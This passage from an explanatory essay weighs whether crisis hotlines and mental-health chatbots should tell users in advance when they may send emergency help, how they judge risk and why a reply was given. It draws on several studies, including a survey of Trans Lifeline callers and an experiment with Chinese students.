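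They want hotlines to say at the start of every contact that they may send help, to describe the possible benefits and harms, and to disclose how they judge imminent risk. They also want hotlines never to send help without consent. A hotline could accept the demands for openness and still reserve the power to act without consent, as the therapist does. Whether it should have that power is a separate question, and Leigh and colleagues note that information about the outcomes is largely unpublished.

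### Whether advance notice drives people away

Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that extra steps could deter people from seeking help. Indirect evidence supports this. Research on other health services links added barriers to people dropping out, and ease is a large part of a chatbot's appeal. One person who wrote to Ajmani and colleagues turned to ChatGPT because it "took the least amount of effort".

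The content of a notice may also discourage people from calling. In the Trans Lifeline survey, 75 of the 210 respondents said they were unlikely to contact a hotline again, and 66 of them said one reason was that they didn't want to deal with emergency responders, including police. About half the respondents were trans, so they are not typical of hotline callers, but an honest notice about the police would probably stop some people from calling.

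An experiment with 768 Chinese college students is more encouraging. In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked the students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for everyday questions about stress and mental health. Some also read that the chatbot was no substitute for professional care and that they should contact a professional or emergency services if their distress became severe or urgent.

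| Average rating out of 5 | No statement about limits | Statement about limits |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of relying on the chatbot too much | 3.10 | 2.66 |
| Intention to seek professional help | 3.34 | 3.77 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot for limited support | 3.28 | 3.48 |

Learning about the chatbot's limits did not make students less willing to use it. When the description also promised to protect their privacy, willingness rose to 4.00. But the questionnaire asked whether they would seek professional help if their distress became severe, which the statement had just told them to do, so some of the improvement may show only that they had read it. The students also had nothing to set up and nobody to talk to, so the experiment can't show what a person in crisis would do if a chatbot asked them to answer three questions first.

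The risk of deterring people is therefore plausible, but nobody knows how large it is. An operator can reduce it by letting people skip the questions and by having the chatbot respond to their message before saying anything about itself.

### Whether a published threshold teaches concealment

If people know what will trigger an alert, they may say less to avoid one. There is good evidence that people hold back when they fear the consequences of speaking openly. Some hotline callers told Leigh and colleagues that they controlled how much danger they revealed because they feared an unwanted response. A professional in Tang and colleagues' study described clients who, after she had acted in response to their suicidal intent, said they would tell her nothing more.

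These accounts don't show that publishing a rule makes concealment worse. A.D. censored himself after a flag that nobody explained, so secrecy can have the same effect. But the callers who held back knew that an emergency response was possible, which gives the objection some support. The objection remains a conjecture until a service compares what people disclose with and without a notice.

Even if the objection is right, it is an uncomfortable argument for secrecy. Secrecy would work only by getting people to reveal things they would have kept to themselves if they had known what might follow. It would stop working once they found out, and they might then avoid the service altogether.

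An operator can explain the consequences without publishing the score or the phrases that raise it. For example, it can tell callers, "If we think your life is in immediate danger, we may send emergency help, and we'll tell you first if we can." That gives callers the information they need to decide what to say. Most people would gain little from also knowing the exact threshold.

### Showing the model's reasoning

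A chatbot could also show users the model's written reasoning. Users might feel manipulated, and Pendse and colleagues worry that people in distress could also feel pathologised. Leila might read "user may be minimising her symptoms" and feel diagnosed. Therapists have such thoughts too, but their training encourages them to reflect on these in private.

This objection is a conjecture based on clinical practice, though a believable one.

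Pendse and colleagues would instead have the interface label a reply as following either the user's own preferences or a fixed safety rule. Such a label is much easier to read. If a stored preference or a filter produced the reply, the operator could generate the label from its records without querying the model.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

The last objection is that no notice can cover everything, which is clear without an experiment. Pendse and colleagues cite reports of people with no history of psychosis who developed it while using chatbots. These people could not have listed their warning signs in advance. Similarly, a notice can warn that software makes mistakes, but it can't warn a particular user that the software will one day mistake a song lyric for a threat.

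Some people also have no calm period in which to read the rules. More than half of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had never tried a helpline. If they ever call one, they will probably learn its rules during a crisis, when they may be able to take in only a sentence or two.

An operator can still decide in advance how it will handle surprises. It could promise to ask the person before involving anyone else, unless a life is in immediate danger, and to tell them afterwards what happened and why. To keep the second promise, it will need an after-the-fact explanation that it has checked.
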